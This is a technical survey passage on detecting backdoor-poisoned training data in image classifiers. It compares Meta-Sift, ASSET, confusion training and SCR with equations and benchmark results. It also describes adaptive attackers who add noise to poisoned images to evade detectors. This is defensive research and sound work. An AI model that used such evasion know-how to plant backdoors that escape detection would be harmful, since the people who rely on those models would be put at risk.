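A clean selection is stronger evidence that Meta-Sift works when the poison ratio is higher. In the main Narcissus test, the attacker had altered 10% of the dog images, so 100 dog images picked at random would include about ten poisoned ones, and finding none is strong evidence. Zeng and colleagues also tried a ratio of 1% in the target class, again without error. At that ratio, though, a random selection of 100 is entirely clean 37% of the time, and three such selections in a row are clean 5% of the time.

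Meta-Sift made no errors even when 40% of the target class (or of the whole dataset, for attacks on every class) was poisoned. At 50%, where the assumption of a clean majority fails, the selected samples contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection would.

The selected samples also worked as a base set. With 100 of them, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of BadNets images, almost the same share as when it used images known to be clean.

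Zeng and colleagues then simulated attackers who know the method and disguise their poisoned images to evade it. The disguises worked against networks that the attacker already had, but when the defender trained new Sifters on the altered data, the 1,000 selected samples were again free of poison. As in the corresponding test of MSPC, the attacker could not respond to the retraining. The disguise also cut the success rate of Narcissus from 100% to below 10%, so only the BadNets test, where the success rate stayed near 90%, provides much evidence about a working backdoor.

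Tests by other groups have had mixed results. He and colleagues flipped some labels in GTSRB, at a poison ratio of 3%, and used Meta-Sift to select 4,000 images. None of the selected images had flipped labels. A simple scan of the losses did as well in that test, so detecting flipped labels may not require a method as complex as Meta-Sift.

Zhang and colleagues had much worse results in transfer learning, where the defender takes a pretrained network and trains mainly its last layers. They used Meta-Sift to select only 1% of each class. On GTSRB with the Blended attack, when a quarter of the target class was poisoned, 16 of the 30 images that Meta-Sift selected from that class were poisoned. A random choice would have included seven or eight poisoned images. With BadNets on the same dataset, zero to three of the 25 to 32 selected images were poisoned, depending on the poison ratio.

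A likely reason is that the frozen layers limit what the classifier can learn or unlearn, so the losses of clean and poisoned images differ less. Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar narrowing in other detectors that rely on losses. Their own method selects images as clean if they stay in the main cluster of their class, with the same neighbours, in several layers of the network. It selected no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests.

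### Asking for more of the data

Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as the requested subset grows. On GTSRB, which has about 39,000 training images, Zeng and colleagues could select about 4,000 images before the subset began to include poisoned ones under targeted label flipping, and about 2,000 under Narcissus. With BadNets, the split was almost perfect at any size. They consider about 5% of the dataset a safe size across attacks, and acknowledge that this is too little to train a good model on directly.

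The decline is expected for a method that selects images by their loss. It first selects the easiest images in each class, which have low losses under every perturbation. Later it has to choose between poisoned images and difficult clean ones, such as a car photographed from an odd angle, and the losses of the two groups overlap. With Narcissus, this overlap probably begins sooner because the poisoned images have correct labels.

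Pal and colleagues tested this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. They asked Meta-Sift for increasing fractions of the clean images and measured the poison in each selection. Its selections were accurate at small fractions but got worse at 80 to 100%. MSPC's selections contained no poison at any fraction.

A small error rate matters more in a large selection. Suppose a method selects 36,000 images, or 80% of the clean total, and includes only a tenth as much poison as a random selection would. At a poison ratio of 10%, the selection would still contain 360 poisoned images, far more than the 25 that Narcissus needs.

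The comparison slightly favours MSPC at the upper end. MSPC's false positives leave only 84% of the clean images unflagged. Its perfect result at "100%" must refer to the images it left unflagged, because a selection of 45,000 images would have to include some that it had flagged. Pal and colleagues also note that Meta-Sift was never presented as a way to identify all the poison. To use it that way, a defender would need a good estimate of the poison ratio to decide how many samples to keep.

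## ASSET: training a detector against a small clean set

A base set of 1,000 trusted images gives the defender a standard of comparison. *ASSET* (Active Separation via Offset; Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a network that should respond differently to clean and poisoned images. Most earlier detectors train a model in the usual way and then look for differences that happen to appear, whereas ASSET deliberately produces a difference. The base set needs no labels, and one way to get it is Meta-Sift, which several of the same researchers developed.

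### Two steps that cancel on clean images

The detector is a neural network f with parameters θ. For an image x, it gives k logits, the raw class scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. ASSET lowers a loss L on the base set B and raises the same loss on the suspect dataset D:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} L(f_\theta(x)) - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} L(f_\theta(x)).$$

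The loss is the variance of the logits:

$$L_{\text{var}}(f_\theta(x)) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(f_\theta(x)_i - \overline{f_\theta(x)}\right)^2 .$$

With ten classes, equal logits give a loss of 0. If one logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, the mean is 1 and the loss is 9. Lowering the loss brings an image's logits closer together, and raising it spreads them apart. The loss does not use labels, so it does not depend on which classes have the higher logits.

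Clean images appear in both sums, with opposite signs. Let C and P be the average losses on clean and poisoned images, and γ the poison ratio. If the base set is representative, the objective equals

$$C - \left[(1 - \gamma)\, C + \gamma P\right] = \gamma\,(C - P).$$

Most of the clean part cancels. What remains is smallest when clean images have low losses and poisoned ones have high losses.

Pan and colleagues found it unstable to pursue both aims at once, so they alternate between a gradient step that lowers the loss on a small batch from B and one that raises it on a small batch from D. If the suspect data have labels, the second step uses cross-entropy instead of the variance because it separates the two groups faster, though the cancellation is then only approximate. An image with equal logits gets a probability of 1/k for every class, so clean images should end up with a cross-entropy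 near ln k, or 2.3 for ten classes, and poisoned images well above that.

### Poison that is rare or slow to learn

This simple version fails when the attacker alters few images, because γ, the weight on the useful part of the objective, is then very small. It is 0.05 at a poison ratio of 5% and 0.0005 at Narcissus's ratio. Random differences between the clean images in two batches do not shrink with γ, so they outweigh the useful part. At Narcissus's ratio, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains any poisoned images.

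In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the simple version already failed at 5%. It caught 39% of BadNets images and flagged 37% of clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. At 20%, it caught 97% of BadNets images and flagged 0.8% of clean ones.

When an attack takes many epochs to learn, the detector has to train for longer, and a large network can memorise which 1,000 images belong to the base set. It then has low loss on those images and high loss on everything in D, including the clean images.

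Pan and colleagues' remedy is to raise the loss only on images that are already likely to be poisoned. The defender first trains an ordinary model on the suspect data, and this model learns the backdoor. Each round of ASSET then works as follows:

1. Draw one batch from B and one from D.
2. Take a gradient step on θ that lowers the variance loss on the batch from B.
3. Train a small network M, with 128 hidden units, on the backdoored model's outputs for both batches. The training target is 0 for images from B and 1 for images from D.
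4. Mark the images from D for which M's output is unusually close to 1.
5. Take a gradient step on θ that raises the loss on the marked images only.

M cannot classify clean images reliably because they occur in both batches with opposite targets. With unlimited data, the best possible M would output

$$\frac{1 - \gamma}{2 - \gamma}$$

for a clean image and 1 for a poisoned one, which has no counterpart in the base set. The first value is 0.49 at a poison ratio of 5% and 0.50 at 0.05%, so the gap does not close as poison becomes rarer. M is also small and works on the model's outputs instead of pixels, which leaves less scope for memorising individual images.

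If a fraction ρ of the marked images are poisoned, and the clean ones among them are typical, the objective becomes ρ(C − P). Suppose a batch of 128 images contains six poisoned ones, and step 4 marks those six and two clean ones. The weight of the useful part then rises from about 0.05 to 0.75. In the experiment with 5% BadNets poison, adding the inner loop raised the TPR from 39% to 99.5%. (Pan and colleagues give an FPR of 5.2% here but 0.55% for the same attack in their main results.)

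ASSET is a nested procedure but not strictly a bi-level problem, because its inner solution, M, does not depend on the outer variable, θ. M depends on the two batches and the fixed backdoored model, so the defender could run all the inner loops first and then train the detector, with the same result. The procedure also does not solve either level to optimality, since each network gets a limited number of gradient steps. Pan and colleagues leave the question of convergence open.

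### Setting the two thresholds

The number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch, so step 4 needs a cut-off that adapts. Pan and colleagues use adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the batch's median relative to the usual spread on that side, with a correction for skewed data. They mark images that score at least 2. This threshold favours precision over completeness because an unmarked poisoned image will come up again in a later batch, while marking clean images works against step 2.

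Pan and colleagues choose the final threshold on the detector's losses to catch as much poison as possible. They set aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, assuming that the attacker altered no more than half. They then fit one bell curve to the remaining losses and flag every image whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below 10⁻⁶. Fitting two curves, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, is less reliable when poison is rare, because both curves tend to fit the clean images, whose losses do not follow a single bell curve.

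For a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. It would almost never flag a clean image if the fitted curve described all the clean losses, but the curve describes only the lower half. If all the clean losses together form such a bell curve, the lower half has a mean 0.8 standard deviations below the overall mean and a standard deviation only 0.6 times as large. The cut-off is then about 2.3 standard deviations above the overall mean and flags about 1% of clean images. The FPRs in the main experiment are similar, between 0 and 0.75% for six of the seven attacks.

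### What Le Cam's bound guarantees

Pan and colleagues support their approach with a classic statistical result, Le Cam's bound. Suppose an image is equally likely to come from a clean distribution P and a poisoned distribution Q. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{TV}(P, Q)\right), \qquad \text{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of images. If TV is 0.9, the best detector errs 5% of the time. If no image can come from both distributions, TV is 1 and the error is 0. Pan and colleagues argue that poisoning always separates the two distributions completely, so a perfect detector exists.

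The bound does not show how to find that detector or how many clean images the search requires. For example, a rule that flags everything outside the base set catches all the poison and makes no mistakes on the base set, but it also flags every other clean image. To do better, the defender has to judge which features are suspicious, and 1,000 images give limited evidence. A natural feature that occurs in 0.05% of clean images, about the same rate as Narcissus's poison, is missing from a random base set of 1,000 about 61% of the time. Whether ASSET works therefore depends on which differences the networks learn easily, which can only be determined by experiment.

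Complete separation of poisoned and clean samples is an assumption that may not hold when the trigger resembles a natural feature. For example, an attacker can use a rotation of the whole image as the trigger, but some clean photographs are tilted too. Wrong labels can still reveal such poisoned images, except in a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors on ResNet-18, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10's test set as the base set. Two of the attacks have not come up before. ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack with optimised perturbations. The rates are percentages, and the last column gives the highest TPR among the six detectors other than ASSET and confusion training:

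| Attack | Poisoned images | ASSET (TPR / FPR) | Confusion training (TPR / FPR) | Best of the other six (TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.5 / 0.55 | 99.0 / 3.72 | 96.9 |
| Blended | 2,500 | 100 / 0.00 | 98.1 / 4.53 | 99.8 |
| WaNet | 5,000 | 90.7 / 8.09 | 95.8 / 2.64 | 82.2 |
| ISSBA | 500 | 95.6 / 0.36 | 96.6 / 4.37 | 80.2 |
| Label-consistent | 500 | 96.2 / 0.75 | 100 / 9.01 | 100 |
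| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 96.6 / 0.39 | 95.2 / 5.44 | 99.4 |
| Narcissus | 25 | 92.0 / 0.34 | 0 / 5.54 | 12.0 |
| Average | | 95.8 / 1.49 | 83.5 / 5.03 | 70.4 |

ASSET found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among a network's internal features, found three, and the other six methods found none. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images, so roughly one flagged image in eight was poisoned. After the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained, Narcissus succeeded 9.7% of the time, and every other attack less than 3%.

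ASSET's lead over confusion training in average TPR comes entirely from Narcissus, an attack that Pan and Zeng helped design. Without Narcissus, confusion training averages 97.5% and ASSET 96.4%, though ASSET still has the lower FPR, at 1.7% against 5.0%.

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images in the BadNets and Blended attacks from 25 to 25,000, or half the dataset. ASSET never missed more than 17. Confusion training missed 3,659 of 10,000 poisoned images in the Blended attack, and all 25,000 in both attacks when half the dataset was poisoned. These results cover only missed poison, not the clean images each method discarded. ASSET took an hour on one graphics processor, including half an hour to train the backdoored model, while confusion training took an hour and three quarters.

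### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, developed confusion training, the closest rival to ASSET. It also uses clean images to force a difference, but it aims for a network that fits only the poisoned samples. The defender starts from a backdoored model and trains it further on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data and one of clean images with random wrong labels. The loss is

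$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[L_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\, L_{\text{mislabelled}}\right],$$

where λ is above 2, so the mislabelled images count for more. Their labels change at every step, which prevents the network from memorising them. Training on them destroys what the network knows about ordinary images. The link between trigger and target label survives, because none of the mislabelled images contains the trigger. The defender then flags the samples whose given label the network still predicts.

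Qi and colleagues repeat the training several times. After each round, they drop the samples with the highest losses. Most of these are clean, so the share of poisoned samples in the remaining data rises. The samples dropped in each round therefore affect the next round of training, as in MSPC.

With 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of at most 3.5%. On the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, it caught over 99% of the poison from three attacks, with an FPR of 0.1%. When the trigger was a rotation of the image, it caught 84%.

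Confusion training can work with fewer clean images than the 2,000 that Pan and colleagues describe as its minimum, and the images don't need labels. Qi and colleagues use the backdoored model's own predictions in place of labels, and they tested the method with as few as 250 images. The TPR stayed above 84%, although the FPR rose as high as 21%. In the comparison with ASSET, confusion training used 1,000 images, half its usual number, which may explain some of its false positives.

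Pan and colleagues attribute the failure on Narcissus to the trigger, which shares features with the target class, and a smaller base set probably does not explain it. Mislabelling clean images of dogs therefore also weakens the response to a dog-like trigger. ASSET could have a similar problem, since flattening the scores of clean dog images should also affect images with that trigger. The inner loop may avoid this if the backdoored model gives Narcissus images more extreme scores for the target class than it gives clean images of dogs.

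### Unlabelled data

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from images without labels. One method, SimCLR, trains it to give similar internal features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. A user then trains a simple classifier on those features with a small labelled set. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images, and confusion training cannot find the poisoned ones because it needs labels. ASSET can still run by using the variance loss in both steps.

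Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. ASSET caught 91.5%, 96.0% and 97.4% of the poison, with a false positive rate below 0.7% each time. Its average of 95.0% was 69.3 percentage points above that of Beatrix, the best of five methods they adapted to unlabelled data.

Much of that gap comes from two attacks with visible patches, which succeeded less than 10% of the time, so there was little for older detectors to find. The third attack, CTRL, alters the image's frequencies and succeeded 81% of the time. Beatrix caught 73% of CTRL's poisoned samples, 24 points less than ASSET. ASSET's TPR also stayed above 90% with three other self-supervised methods, and above 88% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

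In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) compared ASSET with their own detector and found ASSET less reliable. Against CTRL, it caught 90% of triggered images but flagged 30% of clean ones. They also tested two attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which Pan and colleagues had excluded from their study. ASSET caught only 30% of triggered images in one attack and flagged 49% of clean images in the other.

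Half the images in these tests carried a trigger, so a shortage of poisoned images cannot explain the weak results. The nested version was unstable, and Hou, Li and Yao reported its result from the best of ten training epochs. A defender could not pick the best epoch without knowing which images were poisoned, so ASSET would probably do worse in practice.

### Transfer learning

Pan and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained either all their layers or only the last one on new data, testing two attacks in each setting. When the new data came from CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 97.2% of the poisoned samples on average, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

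According to the abstract, ASSET's average detection rate is 33.2 points higher than the best existing method's, but the detailed results show a smaller lead on CIFAR-10. ASSET averaged 97.2% there, 26.8 points above the best competitor, Spectre, a successor to Spectral Signatures that averaged 70.4%. Confusion training averaged 63.8%, a gap of 33.4 points, so the abstract may compare ASSET with the wrong method and also contain a small error. On STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images, ASSET averaged 96.8% and confusion training 94.0%, a lead of less than three points. Confusion training's low average on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to one test in which it flagged nothing.

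Zhang and colleagues tested ASSET and confusion training in transfer learning, giving each method 1,000 clean images. ASSET caught 32% of BadNets images and 23% of Blended ones, with a false positive rate between 1% and 2%. After the model was retrained without the flagged images, BadNets still succeeded 65% of the time and Blended 87%. Confusion training caught no poisoned images, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to many clean images keeping low losses even after the mislabelling.

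The two studies differ in ways that could affect their results. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, or about 2% of the dataset, while Pan and colleagues poisoned 5% or 20% of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the defender lacks the computing power to train a whole network, which ASSET normally does to build its detector. Users with limited computing power may therefore not get the high detection rates reported in the original study.

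### How good the base set has to be

With only ten clean images, one per class, ASSET detected at least 98% of the poisoned samples from BadNets and Blended attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, with an FPR of about 1% or less. The source of the clean images mattered more than their number. When the suspect data was CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, using clean images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, gave a TPR of 98.6%, while using images of traffic signs gave a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 100%.

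Detection also depends on the base set being clean. One poisoned image among its 1,000 lowered the TPR for BadNets from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%. When the base set contains poisoned images, the step that lowers the loss acts on them too, so the two steps begin to cancel for poisoned images as well as clean ones.

The cancellation also requires the base set and the suspect data to have the same mix of classes. When Lin and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 twice as large as the others, ASSET still caught 89% of Narcissus images, with an FPR of 6%. For the other nine attacks, the TPR ranged from 31% to 81% and the FPR from 16% to 37%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the TPR was at most 22% for any attack.

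A mismatch in class sizes is one possible cause. If one of ten classes is twice as large as the others, it makes up 18% of the data, compared with 10% of a balanced base set. This difference would raise the losses of clean images in that class, which could easily outweigh the effect of a small amount of poison.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Pan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the base set, the suspect data and the design of every network. This attacker trains a copy of the detector and adds noise to each poisoned image until the copy gives the image a low loss. The defender then trains new networks on the altered data. Retraining restored detection in the corresponding tests of MSPC and Meta-Sift, but ASSET's TPR fell to 61% for BadNets, 41% for the label-consistent attack and 36% for Narcissus.

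The noise also weakened some of the backdoors. Narcissus succeeded only 25% of the time even without a defence, so its low detection rate matters less. BadNets was the serious case, succeeding 93% of the time with no defence and 58% after ASSET removed the images it flagged. Using the flagged images to make the model unlearn the trigger reduced its success rate to 3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.5% to 89.4%.

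The attack was much less effective when the defender used a VGG-16 network instead of the attacker's ResNet-18. With VGG-16, ASSET caught at least 83% of the poisoned images in all seven attacks, but for Sleeper Agent it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

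## SCR: finding a shared shift in a network's features

Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), a November 2026 method by Yang, Huang and colleagues, uses clean images to examine a network that the defender has already trained on the suspect data, whereas ASSET uses them to train a new detector. SCR estimates what the network's internal features for each training image would be without a trigger, then searches the differences between the actual and estimated features for a shift that many images share. The search alternates between two sets of unknowns, much as MSPC does with its mask and its suspects, though the paper does not describe it as bi-level optimisation.

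Earlier work also looked for poison along one direction in feature space. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) scores each image by how far its features lie along the direction in which its class varies most. That direction may reflect ordinary variation unrelated to a trigger, such as the difference between front and side views of cars. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first rescales the features to even out the ordinary variation, using estimates of the mean and covariance that a few poisoned samples cannot distort much. SCR instead removes the ordinary variation from each image separately.

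### Rebuilding an image from clean ones

Let z be the feature vector of a training image, and z₁ to z_K the features of K clean reference images with the same label. K is normally 30. The core of the reconstruction is a search for the weighted average of the references that comes closest to z:

$$\min_{a} \left\lVert z - \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k z_k \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k = 1.$$

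The residual r is z minus this best average, the part of the image's features that averaging the clean references cannot reproduce. Each image has its own optimisation problem, which is small, with only 30 unknowns, and convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Suppose there are only two features, one for the viewing angle and one that responds to the trigger, and two references at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A clean image at (3, 0) is a quarter of the first reference plus three quarters of the second, so its residual is zero. The weighted average of the references closest to a poisoned image at (1, 3) is (1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 3). Subtracting the class mean of (2, 0) instead would leave (1, 0) for the clean image and (−1, 3) for the poisoned one, and both would still include the viewing angle.

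The constraints limit how much the references can reconstruct. Without them, if two references differed by 0.1 in the trigger feature, weights of 30 and −30 would turn that difference into 3 and reproduce the trigger's effect. A single poisoned reference in the target class could also do a lot of harm, because the reconstruction of a poisoned image could put most of its weight on that reference.

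### Fitting the shift

Within each class, Yang and colleagues treat the residuals as a mixture of two normal distributions. One is centred at zero and represents clean images. The other is centred at an unknown shift u. If both have the same variance σ² in every direction, the model is

$$r_i \sim (1 - \pi)\, \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) + \pi\, \mathcal{N}(u, \sigma^2 I),$$

where π is the poisoned share of the class. The posted paper lacks its appendices, including one that compares several versions of the mixture, but the fitting steps for this simple version follow from the formula. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds u, π and σ² fixed and computes each image's membership qᵢ, the probability that it belongs to the shifted group:

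$$q_i = \frac{\pi\, e^{-\lVert r_i - u \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{(1 - \pi)\, e^{-\lVert r_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2} + \pi\, e^{-\lVert r_i - u \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}.$$

The maximisation step holds the memberships fixed and updates the rest:

$$u = \frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i q_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{nd} \sum_i \left[(1 - q_i) \lVert r_i \rVert^2 + q_i \lVert r_i - u \rVert^2\right].$$

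Here n is the number of images in the class and d is the number of features. The new shift is a weighted average of the residuals, with more weight on likely members.

Suppose five images have one feature each, with residuals of −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4. To keep the arithmetic short, σ² is fixed at 1, and the starting values are u = 1 and π = 0.5. In the first round, the image with residual 3 has an exponent of −(3 − 1)²/2 = −2 for the shifted group and −3²/2 = −4.5 for the clean group. Its membership in the shifted group is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)) = 0.92.

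| Round | q at −1 | q at 0 | q at 1 | q at 3 | q at 4 | New u | New π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 2.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.85 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.19 | 0.45 |
| Final | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.43 | 0.41 |

The image at 1 is a probable suspect at first, but it stops being one as the better-fitting images raise u. The value of u settles near 3.5, the average of the two poisoned residuals.

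The shift u corresponds to the mask in MSPC, since it describes what the suspects have in common. The membership qᵢ is a relaxed version of the sample indicator wᵢ. Both EM steps raise the same lower bound on the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the residuals. The expectation step raises this bound until it equals the log-likelihood, so the fit can never get worse from one round to the next. MSPC's alternation has no such guarantee. Because both EM steps share one objective, neither problem is nested inside the other, and SCR is not bi-level in the strict sense. The reconstruction does not introduce nesting either, because it comes first and does not depend on u.

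A shift in features can also describe triggers that don't use a fixed set of pixels. WaNet changes different pixels in every image, but the network has learned to assign all those images to one label, so their features may well move in a similar direction.

EM can still stop at a poor solution. This doesn't happen in the example, where even a start at u = −1, on the wrong side of zero, leads back to 3.43, but real features have thousands of dimensions. In *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models*, Bing, Kong and Li (2025) note that EM is in general only guaranteed to reach a point where the likelihood is locally flat, but prove that it finds the true groups if it starts close enough and the groups are far enough apart. For two groups, the squared distance between the centres, measured relative to the spread, must exceed some constant times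 log(1/π), where π is the share of the smaller group. Reducing the poison in a class from 10% to 1% therefore only doubles the squared distance that their theorem requires.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed SCAn, a close predecessor of SCR, in *Demon in the Variant* to catch their own attack, TaCT. In TaCT, the trigger works only on images from chosen source classes. The attacker also pastes it onto images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. On traffic signs, the trigger made the network assign the target label to 98% of source-class images but under 5% of the others. In a two-dimensional plot, the features of poisoned and clean images overlapped.

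SCAn splits each class into two groups at random, then repeatedly computes both means and reassigns each image according to which side of a dividing plane it falls on. It then uses a statistical test to check whether two groups fit the class better than one. SCAn estimates both means without constraining either, and assigns each image entirely to one group. SCR fixes the clean group's mean at zero, which also identifies the poisoned group, even when half of the class is poisoned.

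### From a shift to a list of images

A clean class has no poisoned group, but EM will usually find a shift there anyway. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, fitted two equally large normal groups, placed symmetrically around zero, to data from only one. Halving the false separation between the groups took 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much when the groups had unequal, known sizes. Their setting differs from SCR's, but the same kind of error seems likely.

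SCR therefore screens the classes first. It estimates the strength of the shared shift in each class and passes on only the classes above a threshold. Within those, it scores each image by how strongly its residual points along u. An oddly lit car may have a large residual in some unrelated direction and still get a low score. Finally, SCR sets the cut-off for flagging images from the scores of the clean references. (To score a reference, the defender has to rebuild it from the others, since it would otherwise match itself perfectly.)

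Yang and colleagues replaced these components one at a time. The figures are average TPR / FPR in per cent:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7 / 1.96 | 99.9 / 0.43 | 99.8 / 0.23 |
| Class mean as the reconstruction | 90.5 / 0.58 | 77.5 / 0.01 | 44.4 / 0.04 |
| Average of the five nearest references | 80.1 / 0.37 | 88.4 / 0.01 | 65.6 / 0.04 |
| Nearest reference only | 18.1 / 0.16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
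| No class screening | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |
| Length of the residual as the score | 70.2 / 0.72 | 16.0 / 0.02 | 25.5 / 0.03 |

Using only the nearest reference fails because the residual then includes that image's peculiarities, which obscure the shift. Both rates are then zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the method flagged nothing, probably because no class passed the screening. The class-mean result on Tiny ImageNet, 44.4%, is the average that would result from finding all the poison in four of nine attacks and none in the other five. If the screening misses a class, the method misses all the poison in it.

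Without screening, about half of all clean images end up on the list. Yang and colleagues explain that EM fits u to the inspected images and can pick up accidental patterns among them. The references weren't used in that fit, so they score lower, and the cut-off taken from them is too low.

### Results, and what happens to the target class

Yang and colleagues ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Most had poison ratios of 1% or 5%, and the smallest used 50 poisoned images. SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every attack. On each of three other network designs, it found more than 98.9% on average. On the original, unpoisoned datasets, the screening flagged no class and SCR removed nothing.

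The attacks include WaNet, Adaptive-Blend and four clean-label attacks, but not DFST, on which MSPC failed, or Narcissus, which most detectors in the ASSET comparison missed.

The false positive rate counts clean images from every class, but SCR can flag images only in classes that pass the screening, so a low overall rate can still mean a high rate in those classes. On CIFAR-100, 0.43% of the clean images is about 210. If they all come from the target class, SCR discards over 40% of that class's 500 clean images. The corresponding share is about 45% on Tiny ImageNet and a fifth on CIFAR-10. A cut-off near the top of the 30 reference scores would flag only a few per cent of the clean images if they scored like the references, so the overfitting of u probably affects the target class too.

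For TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR of 0.56% amounts to about 560 images. That is more than the target class contains, so at least one clean class must have passed the screening in some runs.

The damage after retraining was modest, however. Without the flagged images, the average attack success rate was 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.1% on the other two datasets. Deleting the same number of images from each class at random left the rate between 60% and 94%. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a network trained on the original clean data.

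With SCR, accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 points lower than after removing the poison perfectly. On CIFAR-100, for example, it was 86.3% instead of 89.9%. These figures are based on few test images. Tiny ImageNet has 50 per class, so one image changes the accuracy by two points. SCR's attack success rates were also slightly lower than after perfect removal, which cannot be due to better detection. The network probably predicts the target class less often because it was trained on fewer clean examples of it.

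SCR also needs a fair amount of trusted data. Yang and colleagues tried 3 to 50 references per class, and the TPR mostly levelled off around 30. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, each equal to 6% of the training set's size. The references also need correct labels, unlike ASSET's. Meta-Sift might supply them, but 6% is slightly more than the 5% that Zeng and colleagues considered safe to select.

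### The comparison with eight detectors

SCAn, SPECTRE and confusion training were among the eight methods that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison. The other five look for different signs of poison:

- PSBD switches off random neurons while the network makes predictions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, found that this moves many clean images to another class, often the target label, while poisoned images tend to keep theirs.
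- Beatrix, the correlation test from the ASSET comparison, comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. It judges each image against what is normal for its predicted class.
- SAM-Beatrix applies the same test to a network trained to keep a low loss even when its weights change slightly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that such training makes the neurons that carry the backdoor respond more strongly to the trigger.
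- FLARE collects abnormal activations from all the hidden layers and divides the dataset into two clusters. It comes from Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*.
- AGPD uses the directions of gradients to identify the target class and then filters the images in it, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*.

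The next table gives the average TPR / FPR in per cent. The last column counts the tests, out of 30, in which a method found fewer than 80% of the poisoned samples.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Tests below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 0 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | 11 |
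| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 12 |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 12 |
| SCAn | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 16 |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | 17 |

SCR has a large lead that does not depend on one or two attacks. The averages don't show how much the other methods' results varied between tests. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in 13 tests, including all three with TaCT, the attack it was designed to detect. In the other 17, it caught at least 90% of the poison with an FPR that rounds to zero, which SCR never achieved. Confusion training found nothing in six tests and did well in most of the others.

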